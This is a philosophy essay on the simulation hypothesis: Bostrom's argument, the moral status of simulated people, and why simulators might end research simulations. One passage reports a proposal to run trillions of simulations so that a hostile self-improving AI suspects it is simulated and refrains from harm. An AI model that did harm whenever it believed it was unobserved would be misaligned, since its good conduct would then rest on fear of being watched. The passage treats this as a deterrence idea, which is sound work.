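# Would simulated observers be disposable experiments? Simulators' motives and the moral status of simulated minds

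## The simulation argument and two meanings of "disposable"

The simulation hypothesis is that our world and our minds come from a computer program running in some other world. Philosophers have argued about it steadily since Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) gave a reason to take it seriously. Much of the debate is about how likely the hypothesis is and whether anyone could find out if it is true. The hypothesis also raises ethical questions about how the people who run such a program would treat the people inside it, and how they should.

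Suppose a historian in that other world wants to know why Europe went to war in 1914. She cannot rerun the real summer, so she simulates it several thousand times with different conditions. In one run the Archduke's driver takes the right road through Sarajevo; in another the Russian army mobilises three days later. Each run contains a continent of people who believe, as we do, that they have childhoods behind them and plans for the autumn. Once she has a run's data point, she deletes it and starts the next. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, uses the same war to show why research requires so many runs. One run or a handful would be enough for entertainment, but finding out what caused the war means running a great many, with different starting conditions, and looking for trends.

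If our world were one of a simulator's experiments, she might end it once it stopped being informative, or leave a famine alone because relief would spoil the comparison. We might then call ourselves disposable to her, which can mean both that she would in fact treat people this way and that she would be entitled to.

A simulator is whoever runs a simulation and can stop or alter it. The parent world is the world that contains the simulator's computer. A parent world may itself be a simulation, since a simulated civilization could build computers and run its own simulations on them. Bostrom compares this to virtual machines, which can run one inside another. The basement level, if there is one, is the world that no other world simulates. A research simulation is one run to answer a question, like the historian's project.

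### Simulated observers

A simulated observer, or simulated person, is a being whose mind and surroundings both run on a computer. The humans in the film *The Matrix* are not simulated observers, because machines feed them a simulated city but their minds run on ordinary brains. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Simulation Scenarios*, draws the same line between "pure" sims and biological beings in a Matrix-like situation. The phrase "simulation hypothesis" often covers both. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, defines it as the hypothesis that we are living in a lifelong computer simulation, which could also be true of a brain in a vat.

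A woman unplugged from a tank wakes up in a body, with some sort of life ahead of her, but simulated people have nowhere to wake up if the historian deletes their run without keeping a copy. Many philosophers also doubt that a simulated person can suffer, though nobody doubts that the woman in the tank can.

Some figures in a simulation may not be observers. Bostrom considers selective simulations, in which the computer fully simulates only a few people, or just one. Everyone else is a "shadow-person", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing suspicious. A historian with limited computing power might simulate most of Europe's population this way. Bostrom is unsure how much computing power this would save, and whether anything could behave indistinguishably from a human being without having experiences.

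### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could carry out 10^42 operations per second. He calculates that simulating every human mind in history would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, assuming 100 billion people, fifty years each, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations for each second of a brain's activity. Those inputs actually give a result about ten times higher than he states, but the error doesn't affect his argument, because even at the top of the corrected range, one such computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind tens of thousands of times a second. He assumes that simulators would save computation on everything else. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when someone uses a microscope.

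He calls a simulation of this whole mental history an ancestor simulation; the term also covers variations on the simulators' history and simulations of people like their forebears. He calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has acquired most of the technology that physical law and limits on materials and energy allow. He then argues that at least one of the following is true:

- almost no civilizations at our level survive to become posthuman;
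- almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations;
- almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

The three possibilities can be called extinction, abstention and simulation. The argument does not establish which one is true. A reader can accept it and still reject the simulation hypothesis by holding that civilizations destroy themselves or that posthumans would rather do other things than run simulations.

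The simulation argument must assume substrate independence to count simulated people as observers. This is the thesis that a mind does not need to be made of any particular material, so a silicon computer carrying out the right processes would have experiences just as a brain does. Bostrom needs only a modest form of it, that copying the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, say down to the individual synapse, would be sufficient for experience. He does not claim that anything that behaves like a human must be conscious. He assumes the thesis without defending it. Greene reports that most philosophers of mind accept substrate independence, but Godfrey-Smith thinks the main reasons people give for it are bad ones. The arguments for and against it matter a good deal for what a simulator owes to simulated people, but Bostrom can do the arithmetic without settling them.

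Let fₚ be the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman. Let fᵢ be the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that at least contain some individuals with both the interest and the means. Nᵢ is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs, and H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. For every unsimulated history, with its H people, there are then on average fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ simulated histories with H people each. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations, fₛᵢₘ, is therefore

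fₛᵢₘ = (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ × H) / (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ × H + H)

and, since H cancels,

fₛᵢₘ = (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ) / (fₚ × fᵢ × Nᵢ + 1).

Suppose that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running ancestor simulations, and that each interested civilization runs a million of them. That gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for each unsimulated one, so fₛᵢₘ is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the fraction would fall to one half only if one posthuman civilization in 100,000 were interested, and to about 1 per cent only if one in ten million were. A million simulations is also a low guess by Bostrom's estimate of what a single planet-sized computer could do. The word "almost" in the extinction and abstention alternatives has to be so strong because simulated people would stay in the minority only if disaster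 or lack of interest were nearly universal.

Cancelling H assumes that civilizations that go on to run simulations have had roughly as many people as those that never do. If the civilizations that never run simulations had enormously more people, most people could be unsimulated even with a great many simulations running. Bostrom records in *The Simulation Argument*, his annotated list of the debate, that a later article reported a bug in the original argument and offered two patches, each of which keeps the conclusion.

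Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. Our estimates of what computers can do come from the physics we observe, and if we live in a simulation, that physics may reveal nothing about the parent world. Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that at least one of the argument's alternatives is true either way. If we are in a simulation, the simulation alternative is true. If we are not, our physics is a fair guide to what mature civilizations could build, and the original argument applies.

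### From a fraction to a belief

Even if nearly everyone lives in a simulation, concluding that we probably do requires a further assumption, which Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. Under this principle, people who know that a fraction x of all those with human-type experiences live in simulations, and have no information about whether they are among them, should have a credence (degree of belief) of x that they live in a simulation. In symbols, Cr(SIM | fₛᵢₘ = x) = x, where Cr is credence, SIM is the hypothesis that one is in a simulation, and fₛᵢₘ is the fraction of people with human-type experiences who are in one.

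Bostrom draws an analogy with genetics. Suppose 30 per cent of a population carry a sequence in their "junk" DNA that has no outward effect. Someone who has never had a DNA test should be 30 per cent confident of carrying it, and it doesn't matter that people in the population have different minds and lives. He also appeals to betting: if nearly everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets that they do, nearly everyone wins. He uses the same reasoning to answer the suggestion that we might be an early generation, living before anyone has built a simulation. We might be, but if everyone who cannot tell makes that guess, nearly all of them will be wrong.

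The principle covers only uncertainty about which observer one is. It does not justify assigning equal probability to rival theories of the world whenever evidence is scarce, the habit that has given indifference principles a bad reputation.

Critics have still attacked this step. By Bostrom's account, Brian Weatherson grants that simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones, which is more than Bostrom himself grants, but rejects the inference because none of the four readings of the principle he considers supports it. Chalmers describes a similar objection, which draws on some philosophers' view that a person's evidence includes things in the world as well as experiences of them. On this view, a woman looking at a wooden desk has the desk itself as evidence, while her simulated double, who has no wooden desk, does not. Most people with her experiences may therefore be simulated, but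 most people with her evidence are not. One reply, as Chalmers notes, is that she cannot know she has the desk as evidence, since that is part of what she is trying to find out. This reply seems right, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who already holds the wider view of evidence.

### How far apart the estimates are

In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly" between extinction, abstention and simulation. Greene takes this to mean a credence of about one third that we live in an ancestor simulation. Bostrom now assigns the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but doesn't give a number, which he says would suggest more precision than he has.

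In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers put the chance that we are in a simulation at "at least 25 percent or so". When an interviewer for Philosophy Now summarised him as thinking this likely, he objected to the word and said that we might be in a simulation and cannot rule it out. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let’s Hope We’re Not Living in a Simulation*, puts the chance at about 0.1 to 1 per cent.

Godfrey-Smith's estimate is lower still, because he doubts that anyone would create so many sims. Chalmers had suggested that even a sceptic should give a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike sims are possible and a 10 per cent chance that someone would make many of them, which multiplies to 1 per cent. Godfrey-Smith accepts the first figure, but he thinks the chance that anyone would manage, and bother, to create billions of simulated people, with every hot shower and skateboard crash in convincing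 detail, is far lower than 1 per cent. Multiplying as Chalmers does then gives less than one in a thousand. Thomas (2024), by contrast, argues by a new route in *Simulation Expectation* that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than in the ground level of reality. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, defends the abstention alternative and so denies that Bostrom's argument lends the simulation hypothesis much support.

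No experiment is about to narrow this range, but the ethical question does not depend on narrowing it. Whether the historian wrongs the people in one of her runs depends on what those people are and what she does to them. This would be true even if we knew that we were not simulated and that the historian was a descendant of ours, not yet born. How likely we think it is that we are simulated does affect how much we should worry for ourselves. Schwitzgebel thinks that even his low figure is high enough for concern. Godfrey-Smith remarks that a figure like 25 per cent ought to change how a person votes, gives to charity and writes a will. Bostrom advises carrying on more or less as before, including brushing one's teeth and being kind to people and animals.

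### Expendable in fact, expendable by right

Much of the ethical question depends on whether simulated people have moral status. A being has moral status when its interests must count for its own sake. Its interests are whatever makes its life go better or worse for it, even if it has no view on the matter, as with a baby's interest in clean water. Someone who smashes a parked car wrongs the owner rather than the car, because nothing can go well or badly for a car. But kicking a dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner doesn't care. Suppose the historian's university forbids her to delete old runs because they are expensive research property. That rule would protect the simulated people as the law protects the car, and it would leave open whether they have any claim of their own.

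However, the interests of a being with moral status can conflict with other interests that also count, and people who grant that an animal matters may still approve of an experiment on it. Simulators could therefore defend their research either by denying that simulated people have moral status or by granting it and arguing that the research is important enough to justify what happens to them.

A being is expendable in fact if those with power over it are likely to end or harm it whenever that serves their purposes. It is expendable by right if ending or harming it for those purposes would wrong no one. The first claim is a prediction about behaviour, the second is a moral judgement, and neither follows from the other.

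During the Second World War, German doctors at Dachau held prisoners in tanks of ice water to learn how long an airman shot down over the sea might survive. Many of the prisoners died. They were about as expendable to the doctors as human beings can be, but the doctors had no right to treat them that way. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted doctors in 1947 for experiments on prisoners, and nobody had to show that the doctors had cared about their subjects to show that they had wronged them.

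Conversely, something can be expendable by right and still be kept safe. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to study their evolution. He and his successors have maintained them for tens of thousands of generations, with frozen samples in reserve. On almost any view a bacterium has no moral status, so destroying the populations would have wronged no bacterium. Provided that nobody else had a claim on them, they were expendable by right. Yet they have been about as safe as laboratory organisms can be, because they are useful. A simulated world might last for the same reason, even if its simulators cared nothing for anybody in it.

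Laboratory mice are a harder case, and closer to the one that troubles people about simulations. Schwitzgebel imagines a simulator who is a scientist and regards us as lab animals whose suffering is irrelevant so long as the hypotheses get tested. People who agree about what usually happens to a mouse at the end of a study still disagree about whether the scientist wrongs it, so those facts cannot settle the question. Schwitzgebel thinks the scientist's attitude doesn't settle it either, because whoever is responsible for our existence and for our happiness or misery owes us benevolence, whatever they feel.

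It is easy to confuse the two claims when thinking about simulations. Someone who pictures the historian's indifference may conclude that the people in her runs are only data. Someone else, convinced that those people matter as much as she does, may conclude that a civilization as advanced as hers would never delete them. Neither conclusion follows, because her actions depend on her budget, her question and the rules she works under, while whether they are morally permissible depends on what kind of minds her program produces and how good her reasons are. The two claims are still connected, because simulators with a conscience will act partly on what they believe about the moral status of simulated people. If nearly all of them refused to run such experiments, fᵢ would shrink, and so would the fraction of people living in simulations.

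## Why an experimenter might switch a simulated world off

Simulators could end a simulated world for practical reasons, without any ill will towards the people in it. Greene bases his account of these reasons on how scientists use simulations now and what programmers do when a program takes over a computer. He argues that we might bring about our own termination by building ancestor simulations, or by finding proof that we live in one. He presents this as one possibility among many, but thinks the outcome would be bad enough that we should take it into account.

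### Many runs on one computer

The historian studying 1914 needs a great many runs because chance affects each one. Suppose war breaks out in 72 per cent of the runs where the Archduke's driver takes the wrong road and in 70 per cent of those where he takes the right one. With a thousand runs of each kind, the two-point gap could easily be luck. With ten thousand of each, luck is unlikely to explain it, but she has still tested only one turning in one city. The runs would give her evidence that no historian has now. Greene points out that they would let researchers separate causes from mere correlations and put probabilities on claims about what would have happened otherwise.

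If our world is a simulation, he adds, it simulates the simulators' past, since nobody here has yet invented the technology they are using. He thinks it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment, because people today want simulations for both purposes and entertainment needs far fewer runs.

All these runs compete for the same computer, which leads to what Greene calls the hanging problem. If you used your computer to simulate yourself working at it, the simulated computer would have to run the same simulation, which would contain another computer, and so on without end. Ancestor simulations would have this problem if the people in them began running their own, because the computer at the basement level has to do the work for every level above it. Even if the nesting stopped somewhere, one such run could use the capacity that the simulators wanted for thousands of others.

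By Bostrom's highest estimate, simulating the brains of eight billion people takes about 10^27 operations per simulated second. If those people built one of the planet-sized computers he describes and used it fully, the simulators would need another 10^42 operations per simulated second, a million billion times as many, unless they knew a shortcut. Bostrom remarked, in a passage that Greene quotes, that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too many resources, and that in that case we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman.

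Programmers usually kill a program that falls into an endless loop or uses up a machine's memory. Greene expects that simulators might do the same, and he notes that setting limits on our own simulations in advance would not reassure us. If we programmed our ancestor simulations to stop just before anyone inside them started another, we would have evidence that our simulators had done likewise. If we allowed five levels of nesting instead, we would have to wonder whether we were already on the fifth.

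The historian might prefer to alter the run, either by changing the simulated physics so that the people's computers fail or by changing the people so that they no longer want to build simulations. Greene argues that a run that departs so far from real physics or psychology may no longer bear on the question she is studying. If a generation of engineers loses interest in computers for no apparent reason, she learns little about what the real generation would have done. He concedes that programmers today kill and restart programs largely because this is simpler and safer than modifying them, and that advanced programmers may have other habits.

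Both problems matter only while the simulator still wants data from the run. A historian studying 1914 could have her answer once the run reached 1920 and stop it there, a century before anyone in it could build a simulation. If we live in a research simulation, either the research question requires data from our own time or the simulators have some reason to keep runs going after they have what they need.

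A simulator could also slow a run down. If she gave a demanding simulation a thousandth of its usual share of the computer's time, the people in it would notice nothing, because their thoughts would slow along with their clocks. Their physics and psychology would not change. But she would wait a thousand times longer for each year of data, while runs that needed less computing waited in the queue. A patient simulator might accept that, but one who wanted a quick comparison probably would not.

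Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, argued that simulators would avoid "stacking", or simulations within simulations, by ending each historical simulation when the technology to make simulations first became widely available. He estimated that this would happen in 2050 and concluded that planning further ahead was futile. His conclusion, quoted in the blog post *Best Abstract I Have Read Today* (2006), gives another reason for ending it then, similar to the relevance problem. Once people have the technology, simulators will struggle to keep them unaware that they are simulated, and people who know will not behave genuinely.

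The 2050 date therefore combines a forecast about our own computers with an assumption about where simulators would stop. Jenkins lists Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, among his paper's keywords. Dates based on such trends are sensitive to the assumed rate of growth. *Simulation Inferences* calculates how long it would take to get a laptop as powerful as 350 billion Roadrunners (Roadrunner was the world's fastest supercomputer in 2008). It would take about 38 doublings, or 57 years at 18 months each. At two years each it would take 76 years, and *Simulation Inferences* calls it dubious that Moore's Law will hold for so long. The 2050 date deserves little weight, though Jenkins's reasons for expecting simulators to stop at that milestone don't depend on it.

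An experimenter's reasons for switching off a simulation depend on what it is for. In *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?*, a note to the Humanist mailing list, Jenkins (2006) gave four uses for realistic simulations: nostalgia, studying history, trying out new kinds of AI, and keeping a spare copy of civilization when the real one is in danger. A researcher may have no use for a run whose people know too much, but someone keeping a simulated civilization as a backup would be unlikely to delete it for making progress.

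### Margaret's program

Greene points out that deciding to build an ancestor simulation gives the builder evidence about whether she is in a simulation herself. In his example, an imaginary computer scientist called Margaret has written a program that will simulate her own past millions of times, with different starting conditions and chance events. Each run takes a few seconds, but to the Margaret inside it, life feels exactly as it does in unsimulated reality. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use her own copy of the program. If she decides against it, she lives out a natural lifespan.

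Margaret would love to see the results. But if she is herself in one of the runs, using the program will kill her. Greene gives the outcomes these values:

| | She is at the basement level | She is in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She does not run it | 0 | 0 |

He makes the results as good as termination is bad, which is deliberately generous to curiosity.

Decision theorists disagree about how a choice like this should go. Under evidential decision theory, Margaret should value each act by how well she can expect things to go given that she performs it. Let p be the probability that she is at the basement level given that she runs the program. The expected value of running it is then

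p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Not running the program is worth 0 whether Margaret is the original or a simulation, so she should run it only if p, the probability that she is the original, is above one half. p is probably far lower. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons for and against running the program as the original, so if she decides to run it, the original probably did too, and so created millions of Margarets. If p is 0.1, running the program has an expected value of −0.8. With one original and a million copies, p is about one in a million and the expected value is almost −1.

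A more realistic Margaret would mind dying much more than she would enjoy the results. If termination is worth −1,000, the expected value of running the program becomes p − 1,000(1 − p), or 1,001p − 1,000. She should then run it only if p is above about 0.999.

Causal decision theorists think someone deciding whether to run the program should ask what her choice would bring about. Her choice cannot change whether she is an original or a copy, so they consider her current confidence, q, that running the program would cause her termination. With Greene's first set of values, running the program is worth (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, which is positive when q is below one half.

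However, q changes as Margaret makes up her mind. Suppose she feels sure that she will leave the program alone. Then the original Margaret probably left it alone too, in which case there are no simulated Margarets and she is the original. That puts q close to zero, so running the program looks safe and rewarding. But as she becomes more inclined to run it, she has to think it more likely that the original ran it and that she is one of the copies. Once q passes one half, she should decide against running it, which makes running it look safe again. Raising the stakes doesn't prevent this reversal. With termination at −1,000, running the program looks attractive only while q is below about 0.001, but q can still fall below that if she is certain enough that she will refrain.

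Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, two causal decision theorists, have analysed Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, a case with the same structure. A man can kill every psychopath by pressing a button. He wants to, but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. According to Greene, their approach would give Margaret no recommendation either way. He considers this a fault, since running the program seems plainly irrational, and he cites other cases where the same analysis gives odd advice. But he doesn't need to establish this, because neither theory recommends that Margaret run the program.

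Her decision is also evidence about whether she is simulated. If she expects to refrain from running the program for reasons that the original would share, she should conclude that nobody ran it and that she is the original. This reasoning becomes important when we ask what our own restraint would be evidence of.

### From Margaret to us

Unlike Margaret, we do not know that nested simulations lead to termination. Greene thinks this makes little difference, because scientists already accept that they should not run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, a safety group examined fears that its collisions might be catastrophic and found no threat. Greene argues that if the group had found even a 0.001 per cent chance of a giant implosion, the rewards would have had to be extreme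 for the work to continue.

The same arithmetic applies to ancestor simulations. Suppose that running them would almost prove that we are in one, that the results are worth 1 and that termination is worth −1,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that our simulators would respond by ending our world, the expected value of running the simulations is 0.99 − 10, or about −9. The experiment is worth doing only if that chance is below about 0.1 per cent.

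Greene himself raises the objection that his reasoning might seem to rule out all technological progress, since every new computer, additional person and expedition to another planet gives the simulators more to compute. He replies that other technologies, even a giant computer proving theorems, need a limited and in principle predictable amount of computing, whereas the computing needed for nested simulations grows rapidly and without limit unless something restrains it.

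This reply is weaker than it looks, because a simulated computer has a fixed capacity, and everything that runs on it, including nested simulations, has to fit within that capacity. A planet-sized machine at full power takes the simulators roughly the same computing power to run whether it is simulating ancestors or proving theorems. The computing power they need grows with the size and number of the machines that the simulated people build. Bostrom's remark about computing demands therefore seems more accurate, since it concerns posthuman civilizations in general. On his account, we also have less to decide, because we could give up ancestor simulations fairly easily but could hardly give up computers.

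### Testing whether the world is simulated

The other danger Greene describes comes from simulation probes, experiments inside a world to find out whether it is simulated. In 2012 physicists led by Martin Savage at the University of Washington proposed one. They reasoned that simulators with finite resources would have to divide space and time into small units, and that this grid might leave a trace in the spectrum of high-energy cosmic rays. They thought current technology might be able to detect the trace if our simulation is an early, coarse one.

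Greene compares testing whether we are simulated to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun does not fire, you have weak evidence that it is empty, which he calls the "boring" result. In the "shocking" result, the gun fires and proves it was loaded, but the shot kills you. A probe that finds no sign of a simulation is also a boring result, because the simulation's grid may be too fine to detect or the simulators may have programmed the observations. No experiment can therefore show that we are not simulated.

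A strange enough observation could show that we live in a simulation. If the observation is accurate, it reveals a simulated world, and if it is an illusion that someone programmed, we are in a simulation anyway. So any value in testing whether we are simulated must come almost entirely from this shocking result, which might ruin the simulators' study. A simulator investigating how world wars affect political systems wants people who behave as her own ancestors did, and her ancestors never discovered that they were in a simulation. Greene allows one exception, a simulation designed to study what happens when people find out.

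He doesn't think philosophers run this risk by writing about the simulation hypothesis, since people in an unsimulated world would write the same things. That answers the joking question at the end of *Best Abstract I Have Read Today* about whether it is ethical to publish a paper that may help end the world by making people aware that they are simulated.

Researchers have already run at least one test of whether we live in a simulation. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on soft errors, the occasional flipped bits that radiation causes in computer memory. If these errors came from radiation striking the simulators' hardware, they should be equally common wherever we put our computer. The rate fell sharply in a shielded underground bunker, which suggests that the radiation comes from our world. This unremarkable result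 leaves the simulation hypothesis about as likely as before.

Many people tell Greene that he is repeating Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. He replies that the usual objections to Pascal depend on the reward being infinite. With an infinite reward, even a very improbable rival god who might reward something else undermines the calculation. Greene treats termination as a large but finite loss, so improbable alternatives barely affect his calculation. Someone who gives the simulation hypothesis zero probability can ignore his warning, but also has no reason to run a probe.

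This is a fair answer to the charge in its usual form, but finite values do not rule out rival simulators who are about as likely as the ones he fears. If simulators who would end our world for making the discovery are no more common than those who would end it for failing to, the two risks cancel and we may as well investigate. Greene's case therefore depends on his evidence that discovery makes termination more likely overall, and his critics dispute this point.

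### Would the discovery spoil the study?

Two philosophers replying to Greene think that simulators might welcome a successful probe. They argue that the simulation hypothesis is plausible only if civilizations readily produce simulations, in which case there are probably many levels of simulation. Our simulators may then be simulated too, and may suspect it. If so, they would urgently want to know what a society does when it discovers that it is simulated, and might even end simulations that seemed unlikely to make the discovery.

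They support this by counting levels. Suppose there are n levels including the basement, and we are equally likely to be on any of the n − 1 simulated ones. Our simulators are at the basement only if we are on the first simulated level, which has probability 1/(n − 1). That probability is 1 with two levels, 1/2 with three, and 1/10 with eleven.

But there is no reason to treat the levels as equally likely when some may contain far more people than others. Let m be the average number of simulations that each simulated world runs, and suppose that every world has the same population. For each world on the first simulated level there are m on the next, m² on the one after that, and so on. The chance that our simulators are at the basement is then

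1 / (1 + m + m² + … + mⁿ⁻²).

The chance equals 1/(n − 1) only when m, the average number of simulations each simulated world runs, is exactly 1. With three levels, it is 1/(1 + m). If each simulated world runs a thousand simulations, the chance is about 0.1 per cent, which helps the critics more than their own figure does. If only one simulated world in a thousand runs a single simulation, and the rest run none, the chance is about 99.9 per cent. Greene argues that simulators would keep m low by ending simulations that start to run their own, so critics can use the count against him only if they first assume he is wrong about that.

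Even if our simulators live in a simulation themselves, they may want to study other things, such as the events of 1914. But by Greene's reasoning, anyone who runs many ancestor simulations has strong evidence of living in one, so it would be surprising if no simulators were interested in probes.

The critics also doubt that discovering the simulation would change much. People would still have jobs, floods and wars to deal with. Greene himself agrees with Chalmers that ordinary beliefs about hands and trees would remain true in a simulation. Many religious people already think that an intelligent being made the world, and they get on with their lives. A physics paper about cosmic rays would not disrupt a simulation run to study Australia's war against the emus, one of the critics' examples. And if people in an unsimulated society mistakenly came to believe they were simulated, the effects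 would be much the same, so simulators could still learn about unsimulated societies from a run in which people make the discovery.

The critics' objection seems right for many research questions and wrong for some. Discovering that we are simulated could hardly affect data on 1914 if the discovery came more than a century later, but it might badly disturb a study of religious belief or long-term investment in our own century. The critics see no reason for a young social worker to change careers, and perhaps she wouldn't. But a confirmed simulator who can end the world at any moment differs somewhat from the God of an established religion, where centuries of custom surround the belief. Nobody knows how people would react. Greene's argument needs a reaction large enough to spoil the particular study we are in, and he cannot know which study that would be.

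Scott Alexander's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) disputes a New York Times article about the danger of testing whether we live in a simulation. It argues that simulators could react to our discovery only if something was watching us, and that anyone able to simulate a planet could also build a monitor to track everything on it. That monitor would detect the experiment years in advance from newspaper reports, and could make the instruments show the wrong result. Simulators who had run thousands or millions of worlds would also have seen such experiments before. Alexander thinks they would expect people to philosophise about simulations, just as they would expect people to develop science or religion.

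Faking the probe's result alters the run, but it reduces the relevance problem. The probe would find nothing at the basement level, so by making it find nothing in the simulation, the monitor would keep the run closer to the history that the simulators want to study. Disabling people's computers takes a run further from that history, so the fix that works for probes does not work for nesting. Alexander calls the worry about computing load "more serious", though he expects that superintelligent machines will be able to advise us before it matters.

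He assumes a very attentive simulator. One commenter on the post had run hundreds of thousands of simulations as a graduate student and scrapped most of them because they were no good. The commenter imagined a simulator who looks at the results a day or two later, finds that she gave the wrong directory for half the output, and throws everything away to start again. Our world would then end for reasons unrelated to our probes or computers.

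### Other purposes and other endings

A simulator's reasons for ending a run would depend on why she started it. Greene takes the historian as his model, while Turchin and colleagues try to list the possible purposes and guess how many simulations each would need. They expect simulations of the first self-improving artificial intelligence to be especially common. A civilization might run trillions of them so that any hostile AI would have to suspect it was in one and would be afraid to do harm. Their list also includes entertainment, historical experiments of Greene's kind, and studies of why no alien civilization has made itself known. They think our simulators are more likely to be aliens than our own descendants, in which case the people of our world would not be anyone's ancestors.

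They think most simulations would end after modelling the arrival of such an AI or an earlier global catastrophe. They agree with Greene that philosophical speculation is harmless but that undeniable glitches could lead to termination. Glitches might also make a simulation collapse without anyone deciding to end it. They conclude that almost all the likelier kinds of simulation face termination within hundreds of years or less. The exception is a "resurrectional simulation", in which a superintelligent AI brings back the dead by simulating their whole world. The people in it are safer because the simulation's purpose is to bring them back.

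The numbers in this scheme are guesses about the projects of unknown beings, so the forecast of a few hundred years is also a guess. The list is more useful for showing how many motives would lead to the same treatment. Curiosity about the past, fear of hostile machines and a wish to be entertained can all leave a simulator with a finished run and a reason to reuse the computer. She might also leave it running. Turchin and colleagues include abandoned simulations, which continue after their creator has lost interest. This would be good for the people inside as long as nobody needed the computer for something else.

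### Incentives without a conscience

In all these accounts, a simulator weighs the data a simulation yields against the computing power it uses. If she considers nothing else, simulated people are in practice expendable once their world uses too much computing power or stops being informative. A simulator who thought it wrong to end their world would have the same limited computing power, but she could not free any by shutting the simulation down. She might instead start fewer simulations, reserve enough capacity for each to continue, or refuse to start any she could not keep running.

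Greene considers whether simulators might feel morally obliged to reward us, perhaps by moving us to a paradise when our simulation ends, but he says that for now this is close to speculative theology. People's moral beliefs already differ so widely that he doubts anyone can reliably predict those of posthumans, even by extending trends in medical ethics as Jenkins tries to do. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on simulators' kindness, but also not to assume that they have none.

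Margaret's reasons for caution are entirely selfish. If she learned that she was the original, p would be 1, and by Greene's values she should run the program at once. Her copies cannot tell their situation from hers, so most of them would make the same choice, and the program would end millions of their lives. The table of values does not include these deaths. Whether it should depends on whether a simulated Margaret has moral status and whether ending her life harms her.

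## Whether our world suggests careless or cruel simulators

Greene doubts that anyone can predict the moral beliefs of people far more advanced than us. But if we are simulated, the world our simulators made is one piece of evidence about them. Schwitzgebel argues from this evidence that we should hope we are not simulated. Our simulation might be so small or brief that much of what we care about does not exist. And if it is large and lasting, he thinks the suffering in it reflects badly on whoever runs it.

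### The size question

A simulation might contain the whole observable universe, 93 billion light years across, and last for billions of years. It might instead contain only you and the room you are in, starting five minutes ago and ending five minutes from now. Schwitzgebel calls a simulation catastrophically small if many of the ordinary beliefs of the people in it are false because the things they believe in don't exist. Such a simulation might be a single city with a false screen at its edge, made-up news from abroad, and invented memories for anyone who returns from a trip. It might have started on 1 April 2024 with the fossils and old buildings already in place. Or nearly everyone in it might be a mock-up without experiences.

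Schwitzgebel thinks that if we are simulated, we should assign a substantial probability to our simulation being catastrophically small. He floats 10, 50 and 90 per cent without choosing between them. Someone who has no idea what simulators want or what resources simulations require can hardly be confident that ours is large. Even our belief that billions of people exist could be open to doubt, however basic it seems. Philosophers who treat some beliefs as fixed points allow that a big enough surprise can dislodge them, and learning that we are simulated would be a very big surprise.

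In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that large simulations are simpler than small ones. Simulators of a large world can choose a few laws of nature and let it run, but simulators of a lone city have to keep everyone's false memories consistent with faked news from outside. Likewise, the obvious way to get convincing fossils is to simulate the past that produced them. Schwitzgebel answers that simple laws are only one kind of simplicity, and that a planet contains far more people and events than a city. Simulators could also wait until someone notices an inconsistency, then repair it and rewrite that person's memory. Chalmers himself allows that they might save money by simulating only the solar system and faking the stars beyond it. For the same reason, they might simulate only a city and fake everything outside it.

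In his published reply, *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) asks where the false memories would come from. Suppose only New York is simulated, and he remembers a long video call with a colleague in California. Something must have produced the colleague's half of the conversation, and anything good enough to fool a friend would be close to a full simulation of the colleague. The same applies to everyone else New Yorkers call, and to the people those people talk about or show on camera, so simulating the city would soon require simulating the planet. Something like a chatbot could stand in for absent people, but a chatbot that good would itself be a detailed simulation of a person, though perhaps not a conscious one.

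Chalmers sees no natural stopping point between a simulation of most of the Earth and a "tiny" one, such as a person alone in a room for a few minutes, for whom the simulators need to supply hardly any memories. He finds tiny simulations odd because large ones have clear scientific uses, while it is unclear why anyone would want a tiny one. He sets aside simulators who directly control people's thoughts, since someone could do that to a brain without simulating anything.

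His reply works better against the lone city than against the lone person. A simulator could run a whole planet once, save it, and copy one person out of it as often as she liked. The historian studying 1914 might take the German chancellor from a saved run of that July and put his decision to a billion copies of him, each in a room with a telegram on the desk. Each copy would remember the original's childhood and country in full detail, and each might last ten minutes. She would have a good scientific reason to do this. Schwitzgebel's earlier newspaper essay, *Let's Hope We Don't Live in a Simulation* (2022), mentions that our own simulations are easier to build when programmers duplicate them from a template.

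### Counting people instead of simulations

Even if small simulations greatly outnumber large ones, most simulated people may still live in large ones. Suppose a civilization runs a million simulations of one person alone in a room and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. The planet then has a thousand times as many people as all the small simulations combined. One of these people who knows only this should be about 99.9 per cent confident that she is on the planet.

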